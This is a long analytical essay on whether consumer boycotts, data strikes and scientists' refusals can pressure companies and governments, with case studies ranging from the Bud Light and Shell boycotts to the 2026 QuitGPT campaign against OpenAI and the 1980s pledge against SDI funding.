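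Bud Light's sales stayed down for months after prominent conservatives called for a boycott in April 2023, when the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Harvard Business Review's *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) reports that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years, and were still down 32% in the last quarter of 2023. A separate study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen followed 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light. They bought 34% to 37% less of it and replaced about half of the missing beer with other brands, according to the blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026).

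### Why Goya recovered and Bud Light did not

The two brands differed in so many ways that comparing their totals cannot show which difference mattered. Comparisons within each boycott are more useful.

How easily customers can switch probably affects how well a boycott works. The Goya boycott hurt canned beans more than adobo seasoning, which has few close equivalents, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023). Bud Light drinkers could pick up a Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same shelf, and many people struggle to taste the difference. Switching is much harder for Spotify users, who would lose years of personalised playlists.

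Boycotts also work better when other people can see what someone buys. Bud Light customers who described themselves as social drinkers were more likely to stop buying it than those who mostly drank in private. People rarely know which brand of beans their neighbours buy. King gives a similar explanation for the boycott of SoulCycle, a chain of exercise classes whose parent company's chairman planned a fundraiser for Trump in 2019. The customers were mostly liberal and exercised together, so anyone who kept going risked looking bad in front of friends.

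Only about 7% of US households regularly bought Goya and could boycott it, whereas any household could join the buycott. Bud Light, by contrast, had customers across the political spectrum, so a stance on either side could have offended many of them, and no comparable buycott followed. The company put the managers responsible on leave and returned to advertising with traditional American themes. These responses probably kept the story in the news and gave progressives little reason to start buying the beer.

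Then shops and bars gave Bud Light less space, and sales fell further even among people who had no objection to it. The decline in Democratic counties grew over the year. The loss of space may be the best explanation for why sales stayed down, because shoppers who forget about a boycott still can't buy a beer that the shop no longer stocks.

A boycott can badly damage a brand without badly damaging the company that owns it. Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch, had other beers to sell. It has been moving marketing money to Michelob Ultra, which overtook Bud Light by US volume in September 2025, according to Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026).

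### Grapes and an oil platform

Two famous victories from before purchase data was available fit parts of this pattern. In September 1965 grape workers around Delano, California, went on strike. Growers brought in other workers, so the strikers' union, which became the United Farm Workers, asked shoppers to boycott grapes from individual growers. When the largest grower, Giumarra, started shipping its grapes under other growers' labels, the union extended the boycott to all California table grapes. In July 1970 the main Delano growers signed union contracts.

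Shoppers could easily do without grapes, and pickets outside supermarkets made their choice public. The union also had staff in distant cities who kept the campaign going for years. But when the contracts it had won ran out in 1973, most of the growers signed with a rival union, the Teamsters. Farm workers gained the right to choose a union by secret ballot only when California passed a law in 1975.

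Shell gave in much faster. In 1995 it planned, with the British government's approval, to sink the Brent Spar, an old floating oil store, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the structure at the end of April. Drivers in Germany and neighbouring countries boycotted Shell's petrol stations, and the press reported that sales at German stations fell by 20% or more. On 20 June Shell abandoned the plan, hours after the prime minister, John Major, defended it in Parliament.

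One brand of petrol is an almost perfect substitute for another, and people buy it where passers-by can see them. The demand was also narrow, since Shell could dispose of one structure on land and keep producing oil. Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overstating how much oil was left in the structure, which suggests that a boycott's success doesn't prove its claims were right. In 1998 the governments of the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban the dumping of nearly all such structures. On the five-level scale, the campaign went from changing one company's plans to changing the rules for a whole industry, although governments took the last step.

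These cases are famous because they succeeded. Many forgotten boycotts must also have had easy substitutes and a narrow demand, so the two successes cannot show how often that combination works.

### Tesla and Target in 2025

Nearly every condition favored a boycott of Tesla. Cars are very visible purchases, rival electric models were easy to find, and many electric car buyers disliked the politics of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who joined the Trump administration in 2025. Protesters gathered at showrooms and urged people to sell their Teslas.

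In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared new registrations in Democratic and Republican counties over time. They estimate that Musk's political activities reduced Tesla's US sales by 1 to 1.26 million vehicles from October 2022 to April 2025, and raised rivals' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17% to 22%. Most of that period came before the protests, so the figure measures a wider backlash rather than an organised boycott.

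The estimate may also be too high, because it implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold about a million cars a year in the United States. Its best year was about 671,000, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Industry analysts were sceptical, though Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built the extra cars. Comparing counties is a good way to show that sales in Democratic areas fell behind, but turning that gap into a national total requires further assumptions about how many cars Tesla would have sold without Musk's politics.

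In April 2025, as Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit, Musk said he would spend much less time on government work. This may not have been a concession to the boycott, because his temporary post was limited to 130 days a year, which would have run out around the end of May anyway.

The effect of the Target boycott is harder to measure. In January 2025 the retailer ended its diversity goals, and Black church leaders and activists called for a boycott. Sales at comparable stores and online fell 3.8% in the quarter from February to April. The chief executive, Brian Cornell, said the causes included the reaction to the diversity decision, tariff worries and weak consumer confidence. Even if the boycott caused the whole decline, it cost Target less than $1 billion in a quarter with sales of nearly $24 billion. Target did not restore the goals that year. Conservatives had attacked its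 Pride Month products in 2023, and it had removed some of them, so restoring the goals would have risked another boycott from conservatives.

### When boycotts win

Managers deciding whether to concede to a boycott compare the cost of conceding with the cost of holding out, which depends on how long they expect the boycott to last. Suppose a boycott costs a company $1 million in profit a week and conceding would cost $10 million. Managers who expect the boycott to fade within three weeks will wait. If they expect it to last six months, they face a loss of $26 million and should concede at once. Online anger over Goya and Spotify died away within two weeks, so waiting is often sensible. King has suggested that waiting becomes more sensible as boycotts multiply and the public moves quickly from one to the next.

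Boycotts therefore work better when an organisation can keep them in the news, as the farm workers' union did, and when the target is a large, well-known company whose reputation is already declining. Lost sales add to the pressure when customers can switch easily and publicly, and when few other people want to buy in support of the company.

A clear demand matters too. The people who abandoned Bud Light badly damaged the brand, but they made no single demand that the company could meet to end the boycott. When every company in an industry does the same objectionable thing, campaigners may have to boycott them all, as the grape pickers did, or customers will switch to another offender.

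Finally, the companies could afford to meet the successful demands. Toyota dropped an advertisement, and Shell gave up the cheapest way to dispose of one structure. The grape growers made the most expensive concession, accepting higher labour costs after a strike and years of boycotting, but they could still continue growing grapes.

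## Can a boycott slow the company that makes an AI product?

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026, asked people to cancel ChatGPT. It had much of what earlier boycotts had needed to succeed. OpenAI was famous and losing market share, the press covered the campaign widely, and customers could switch to a similar chatbot in minutes. But the campaign did not visibly slow the company. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion in December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Paying users rose from about 59 million, counting business accounts, to more than 100 million.

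### Three grievances

The campaign started over political donations. Public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. Others joined after learning that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool that used an OpenAI model. By February, more than 17,000 people had said on the campaign's website that they had cancelled or would cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Some users were already annoyed with OpenAI for dropping the popular GPT-4o model and putting advertisements in ChatGPT.

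The third grievance was OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. On 27 February Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI announced its deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract included technical safeguards against abuse. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, QuitGPT said OpenAI had agreed to "killer robots and mass surveillance". Demonstrators gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March.

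The QuitGPT campaign claimed 1.5 million participants just after the deal and 2.5 million about a week later. The deal doesn't explain all of that growth, because the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, was already citing 700,000 before it. The campaign had also changed who counted as a participant. The earlier figure of 17,000 counted people who had pledged to cancel, but the 2.5 million included anyone who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). A footnote on QuitGPT's website gave a similar definition. The total could therefore include people who shared a post but kept paying OpenAI.

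The organisers later told Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information, that 4.5 million people had joined. In the interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, they estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Nobody has verified that estimate. If it is right, about 4% of participants cancelled a subscription because of the campaign.

They also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI has no public share price, so they probably calculated this figure from lost revenue. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year. The claimed loss is about 30 times that, roughly the multiple of annual revenue at which investors were valuing the company. Even if the figure is right, it is only 0.2% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

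### Uninstalls and daily users

The best independent data come from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the previous day on Saturday 28 February. From then until 3 March, they averaged three times the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose 775% in a day. The boycott's organisers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%.

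Lee did not say how many people uninstalled the app, and a large percentage increase can start from a small number. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Daily use is a better measure of how many people left. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but many people use it for work or school and take the weekend off. Compared with the previous week, the drop was 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

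The same weekend was far more important for Anthropic. Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first a month later. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* cites a second analytics firm, Appfigures, which found that Claude's daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time on 28 February. Sensor Tower found that this happened two days later. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, while OpenAI might have struggled to distinguish the loss from a normal weekly dip.

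OpenAI was already losing market share before anyone organised a boycott. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that its share of US mobile chatbot use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. *OpenAI’s ‘flatlining’ subs in Europe* (Edwards, 2025) uses bank transaction data to show that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in Europe's largest markets had stopped growing by autumn 2025. ChatGPT would therefore have lost some users to competitors in March 2026 even without a boycott.

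### What OpenAI changed

The organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives commit to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups. They also demanded that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

OpenAI partly met the second demand. In early March, Altman announced an amendment to the Pentagon contract that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans. The organisers say he also told staff that the handling of the deal had been a mistake. On the five-level scale, the admission is a level-one outcome and the amendment is level two. QuitGPT can claim some of the credit, but OpenAI's employees were objecting at the same time, and the company would have had good reason to amend the wording to keep both its staff and its contract, even if no customer had left.

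The organisers evidently did not think they had won. They had promised to continue until OpenAI met both demands and someone verified it, and in June young activists were still urging people to delete ChatGPT, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

Neither demand was about the pace of AI development. "We are not an anti-AI movement," the organisers told Psst.org. The campaign's effect on OpenAI's income is still useful evidence, because a boycott over pace would also have to threaten that income.

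### What ten million departures would cost

The yearly loss from a boycott is the number of people who leave, times the share of them who were paying, times twelve months' subscription. Alberto imagined 10 million people leaving, far more than QuitGPT claimed, and assumed that 5% had paid $20 a month:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × $20 × 12 = $120 million a year.

OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion in revenue in 2026, so the loss would have been 0.4% of the total. (Alberto gives 0.33%, which is a slip.)

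OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, had grown to about $50 billion by the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The share of users who pay has also risen, to 8.3% (about 100 million out of 1.2 billion). If 10 million typical users left now, OpenAI would lose $200 million a year, again 0.4% of its revenue.

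However, subscribers may be more likely than other users to join a boycott, because they have something to cancel. The table shows how the loss changes with the share of the 10 million who had been paying.

| Share who paid | Yearly loss | Share of $30 billion | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 8.3% | $200 million | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 25% | $600 million | 2.0% | 1.2% |
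| 50% | $1.2 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 100% | $2.4 billion | 8.0% | 4.8% |

The $50 billion figure is generous because OpenAI adds a projection of future usage to its subscription income, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion over a year. Using that figure would make the percentages in the last column a quarter higher, but still small. To cut $50 billion by a tenth, about 21 million paying subscribers, roughly one in five, would have to leave for a year.

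OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, or about $123 million a day. Over a full year, losing 10 million typical users would add less than two days' worth to that shortfall, and the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT claims would add about nine hours' worth.

New users also quickly replace those who leave. ChatGPT gained over 300 million weekly users between the end of February and early December, more than a million a day. At that rate, it would take a little over four days to replace the 4.5 million people who joined QuitGPT, even if all of them had left.

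Even so, OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes that quarter's nearly 50% jump in revenue as a rebound from slower growth. The slower period probably included the months just after the Pentagon deal. But a loss of 200,000 subscriptions would be far too small to explain a slowdown that investors noticed.

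### Where the money comes from

Many people who left ChatGPT switched to another frontier lab's product. QuitGPT recommended some smaller services that emphasise privacy or open-source software, but it also recommended Claude and Google's Gemini. This made sense for a campaign about donations and weapons, but would make much less sense for a campaign to slow AI, because each $20 OpenAI lost could help pay for Anthropic's next model.

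Easy switching was also why the campaign attracted people. Bregman argued in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* that the great boycotts worked because anyone could buy a different brand "on a Tuesday afternoon". In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged the public to boycott generative AI as a whole, on the grounds that the labs admit to doing something dangerous and have no serious plan for the risks (*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, 2026). Such a boycott would stop money from moving between labs, but far fewer people are likely to join because it asks them to give up a tool that many now rely on.

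OpenAI earns very little from each free user who might join a boycott, and it has to pay for the computing power they use. ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Spread over about 1.1 billion people who don't pay, that is $2 to $3 each per year. If a free user costs more than that to serve, OpenAI saves money in the short run when the user leaves. But it also loses a possible future subscriber, and a falling user count would worry investors. Free users will also gain leverage if advertising keeps growing.

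Businesses supply much of the rest of OpenAI's income. OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so this split is a rough estimate. If all 100 million paying users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, just under half of the $50 billion. Advertising adds about 5%, which leaves nearly half for businesses and software developers. The consumer share could well be smaller, because the 100 million probably include some business accounts and OpenAI sells cheaper plans, though it also sells much more expensive ones. OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

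Anthropic depends on consumers even less. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates its annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. If businesses still supply about 80%, as PitchBook estimated in June, other customers supply about $16 billion. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, based on data from the payments company Ramp. That was soon after the boycott, but Anthropic's share of business spending on language models had already grown from 12% in 2023 to 40%, according to Alberto.

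One offshoot of QuitGPT shows how consumers might reduce this business income. At the University of Edinburgh, a campaigner collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, which the organisers say is worth over $1 million a year. That is about as much as 4,200 ordinary subscriptions bring in. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose more than eight times as much per signature as it does when one subscriber cancels. Universities, charities and city governments have to answer to their members or voters, which makes them easier to persuade than most companies.

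Investors covered about 60 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent in 2025, when the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. QuitGPT argued on its website that such losses made OpenAI fragile and that a boycott could "push OpenAI over the edge". It said the company was losing three times what it earned, but the figure for 2025 was 1.6 times. With $130 billion on its balance sheet, OpenAI could go on losing cash at this year's rate for almost three years. A boycott would have to frighten investors to shorten that period by much.

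### Reputation, staff and investors

The strongest argument for boycotting a frontier lab is that customers can influence people who matter more to the lab than the customers themselves do. This fits King's research on earlier boycotts, in which press coverage and a declining reputation seemed to influence companies more than lost sales did.

OpenAI's investors react to signs of weakness. When news came out in December that its annualised revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below plan, shares in several AI-related companies fell, including a 12% drop in one day for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after lowering both its valuation and the amount it wanted. It plans to go public in 2027, so it needs to look like a growing company.

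A boycott could therefore harm OpenAI by making it miss a target, even while its revenue was still rising. But the December shortfall shows that the miss would have to be large. If $50 billion is 20% below plan, the plan was about $62.5 billion and the gap was about $12.5 billion, which is what 52 million subscribers pay in a year. Forlini attributes the shortfall at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2, and Landymore attributes it largely to that. Customers who thought a rival's model was better seem to have done far more damage than customers who objected to OpenAI's politics.

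A boycott may also make a lab a less attractive place to work. The QuitGPT organisers say that many people in the industry thanked them and that some talked of leaving their jobs to join. They also point to prominent resignations after the campaign began, but they have an interest in linking the two, and employees had their own reasons to object to the Pentagon deal. Even so, a boycott that drove away a few of a lab's best researchers could easily hurt it more than the cancellations did. Anthropic's revenue per employee, $6.6 million, is about what 27,500 subscribers pay in a year at $20 a month, though that average is a crude guide to what one person is worth to a lab.

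A lab can also gain from a boycott of its rival, and this may be QuitGPT's most lasting influence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Claude's rise in the App Store to suggest that Anthropic's claim that its mission fits the market may be truer than critics had assumed. If managers at other labs drew the same conclusion, they would have a commercial reason to refuse some military uses. Anthropic's gain was probably modest, though. Even if all 200,000 people who cancelled had bought a $20 Claude subscription, they would supply less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current revenue. These customers were also rewarding a lab for limiting how people use AI. Customers have not yet had a chance to reward a lab for delaying a better model, which would mean paying for a worse product.

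On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on reducing AI risks, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). They included winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes, Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, and the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

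Anthropic's shares began trading the next day (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). According to Landymore, the company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. Technology shares had fallen sharply that month, which explains the slightly low valuation better than the statement does. Most large buyers had also probably placed their orders before they could have read the statement. But investors may have ignored it mainly because it gave them no financial reason to worry, since a company that races to build a powerful technology can look like a good investment.

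The statement could matter more to Anthropic's employees and the people it hopes to hire. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Researchers from that movement are among those most likely to care whether the company deserves its reputation. It is too early to tell whether fewer of them will apply for jobs there.

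### Withholding data

Users of an AI product can also give the company data, and they could refuse to. Researchers call an organised refusal a data strike. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested the idea on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers. They removed the ratings of various groups of users from a public collection of film ratings and measured how much worse the recommendations became. They concluded that data strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott, because customers who leave and delete their data deprive the company of data as well as revenue.

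Vincent and Hecht (2021) then simulated "conscious data contribution," in which users give their data to a competitor. In some cases, a small rival that received data from 20% of users reached 80% of the larger company's best possible performance. A ChatGPT user who moves to Claude and lets Anthropic train on the conversations is doing something similar.

This result is discouraging for strikers, though. If data from a fifth of users is enough for 80% of the performance, a company that lost the other four-fifths would still have a product 80% as good. The first data a company collects improves its product much more than the last, so a strike has to be enormous to do serious damage, while a modest contribution of data can help a rival a great deal. Data strikes are therefore better suited to weakening one company's lead than to slowing an industry.

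Large language models are also harder to deprive of data than film recommenders. Language models learn mainly from text that people put online years ago, and labs already have copies. ChatGPT users can turn off training on their conversations, but one person's conversations are a tiny part of the data OpenAI has.

Website owners can withhold much more training data than individual users can. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the sites behind C4, a collection of web text that many developers have trained on. In a single year, owners barred AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, from at least 5% of all the text in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. The restrictions work only if crawlers obey them, and they apply only to future copying.

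Many owners, however, are willing to sell. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, a trivial sum for Google. The people who wrote the posts usually have no say in such deals. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or altered their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended the users. Because owners can license their data, withholding it has largely become a way to negotiate a price, which the richest labs can afford.

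Labs also rely increasingly on synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models. A model can attempt millions of mathematics or programming problems while software checks the answers, and the lab can train it on the successful attempts without any new text from customers. However, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models deteriorated when each generation was trained mostly on the previous one's output, but labs can avoid much of this problem by mixing synthetic data with the human writing they already have, which a strike would not remove.

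Users probably have the most leverage when they withhold data that labs can't buy in bulk or generate, such as records of how people correct an AI agent as it does their work. Businesses produce many of these records and already withhold a good deal of them, because the large labs generally promise not to train on business customers' data without the customer's consent.

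## Did scientists' petitions and refusals change weapons policy?

Scientists have seldom stopped a government from building a weapon by signing petitions or refusing to work on it. They had more influence when politicians wanted expert advice on whether a weapon would work or a treaty would hold. Of the four best-known campaigns between 1945 and the late 1980s, only the campaign against President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence involved thousands of scientists pledging to refuse funding for the work.

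### The atomic bomb, 1945

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard had softened an earlier draft to win more signatures.

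The signers did not threaten to stop work. A threat would have come too late anyway, because the project had tested its first bomb the day before the petition's date. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until 1 August, a week after the order to bomb Japan went out. Truman was at a conference in Germany and probably never saw it.

Historians agree that the petition did not affect the bombing. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, writes that the scientists who organised politically during the war wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place instead of using it, to share information about it with the Allies, and to put nuclear energy under international civilian control. They had some success only with civilian control, when Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission.

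A refusal would have had more leverage before the bomb existed, but hardly anyone considered refusing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project continued without him. Victor Weisskopf, who stayed, later wrote that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". He recalled that his doubts faded as he became absorbed in the daily technical work. People may therefore become less willing to refuse as a project nears success, which is when its dangers are easiest to see.

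### The Göttingen declaration, 1957

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. A week later 18 of the country's leading nuclear scientists, most of them physicists, replied with a declaration from Göttingen. The signatories, who included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind and promised not to help make, test or use any.

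The scientists gave up little by making the promise, because West Germany had no bomb programme for them to leave. It had agreed in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Adenauer was hoping for American ones. He first told the scientists that this was a question of foreign policy, about which they had no special knowledge. Then he invited five of them to talks in Bonn, which ended in a conciliatory joint statement. His party won an outright majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army to use nuclear weapons, with the United States keeping the warheads.

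West Germany never built a bomb, but the 1954 agreement and the country's dependence on its allies explain this better than the declaration does. The scientists' refusal might have mattered if a secret plan to develop nuclear weapons with France and Italy had gone ahead, but Charles de Gaulle ended that plan in 1958. Historians mostly credit the 18 with making nuclear arms a public issue and encouraging the mass protests of 1958.

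### Pauling's petition and the test ban

Many more scientists signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling, which asked less of them because it didn't require a promise to stop any work. Pauling began collecting signatures in May 1957 for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. By January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries had signed, and Pauling delivered the petition to the United Nations. In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused, and the senators let the matter drop.

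The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing from late 1958 until 1961. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's peace prize on the day the treaty took effect.

The petition was one of several pressures towards a treaty. Fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both sides a strong reason to reach an agreement. Bridger emphasises scientists inside the government, who pushed President Eisenhower towards a test ban. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, later played a key role in getting the treaty ratified. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives far more credit to the worldwide protest movement, of which Pauling's petition was a part. These accounts are compatible, since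 protest could make a president want a treaty and advisers could tell him whether the other side could cheat. The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), paid for research on lasers, particle beams, interceptor missiles and the software to control them. Critics called it Star Wars. In spring 1985 the Pentagon office in charge began recruiting university researchers and soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

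James Ionson, who ran the recruitment, said that academics would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and make Congress more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985). MIT's president, Paul Gray, accused the programme of trying to use universities as political instruments. Ionson later called the claim that the university programme was partly meant to win support on campus "absolute garbage", Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

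Two young physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, responded with a pledge of non-participation, which soon merged with a similar one from the University of Illinois. Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the full text. The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that nobody could build a shield reliable enough to protect the population, and that a weaker one would speed up the arms race. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They said one person's refusal mattered because a researcher who took the money would lend a university's name to the programme just when its managers wanted prestigious names to win over Congress.

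By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments approached had signed a similar pledge by early November, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

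Physicists' opinions were more mixed than those numbers suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying SDI by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many physicists who opposed the system therefore did not object to the kind of work that universities would do for it. Engineers seem to have been less reluctant to take part. Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, Physics Today reported in November 1985.

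The pledge bound each signer immediately, no matter how few others signed. Signing was a small sacrifice for a theorist who would never have applied for SDI money, but a laser physicist could lose a large grant. Each refusal also left more money for the researchers who did apply, so they could profit from the campaign, unlike ordinary free riders, who only avoid the burden of joining one.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories were in a harder position because they seldom controlled who paid for their work. For some, signing would have meant promising to resign. In 1986 a group of them instead wrote an open letter urging Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, withdrawing their approval without refusing any work.

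### Threats and academic freedom

The Pentagon could also withhold money from the scientists. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, who was about to become its head of research, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". The Pentagon controlled 73% of all federal research and development money by the following spring, according to Robert Park of the American Physical Society, quoted in *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* (Physics Today). Hicks's threat therefore extended well beyond SDI grants.

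Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. Ruina (1987), in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' concern about the programme's goals but objected to the pressure on colleagues. Ruina feared that academics, who constantly judge each other's work, would start judging which causes were right as well as which research was good. Siekevitz replied, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, that politics already decided who got research money, so scientists should be free to resist political pressure and to tell others they were doing so. Siekevitz agreed that organised resistance could harm universities, but thought a nuclear arms race could obliterate them.

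Asking a colleague to sign is ordinary free speech. Ruina's objection is stronger when the person asked is a graduate student or junior lecturer whose career depends on the people asking. Some campaigners at Cornell had wanted to go beyond persuasion and ban SDI research from campus, but they dropped the idea. A university vice-president believed they had realised that a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

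### Did the pledge slow SDI?

The signers hoped to persuade Congress not to support the programme. The table shows how much presidents requested for SDI and how much Congress granted, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. It covers only Defense Department money. Each US fiscal year starts the previous October, so Congress settled most of the 1985 budget in 1984.

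| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Granted ($ billion) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% |

Congress cut the SDI request by about a fifth for 1985, before the pledge existed. It made deeper cuts for 1987 and 1988, when the campaign was at its height, but still gave SDI more money each year than the year before. If Congress had granted 78% of the request in those two years, as it had for 1985, SDI would have received about $0.5 billion more in 1987 and $0.4 billion more in 1988. Even if the pledge caused that entire difference, it slowed the programme's growth only modestly.

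The pledge probably caused only part of it. Congress was trying to reduce a large budget deficit, and SDI's requests were rising fast. Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) reports that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the programme was failing for technological, strategic, fiscal and, above all, political reasons. In May 1986, 49 senators signed a letter complaining that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology had progressed. This was a milder version of the pledge signers' technical argument, but the senators could also have heard it from their own staff or government scientists, or inferred it from the programme's repeated changes of plan.

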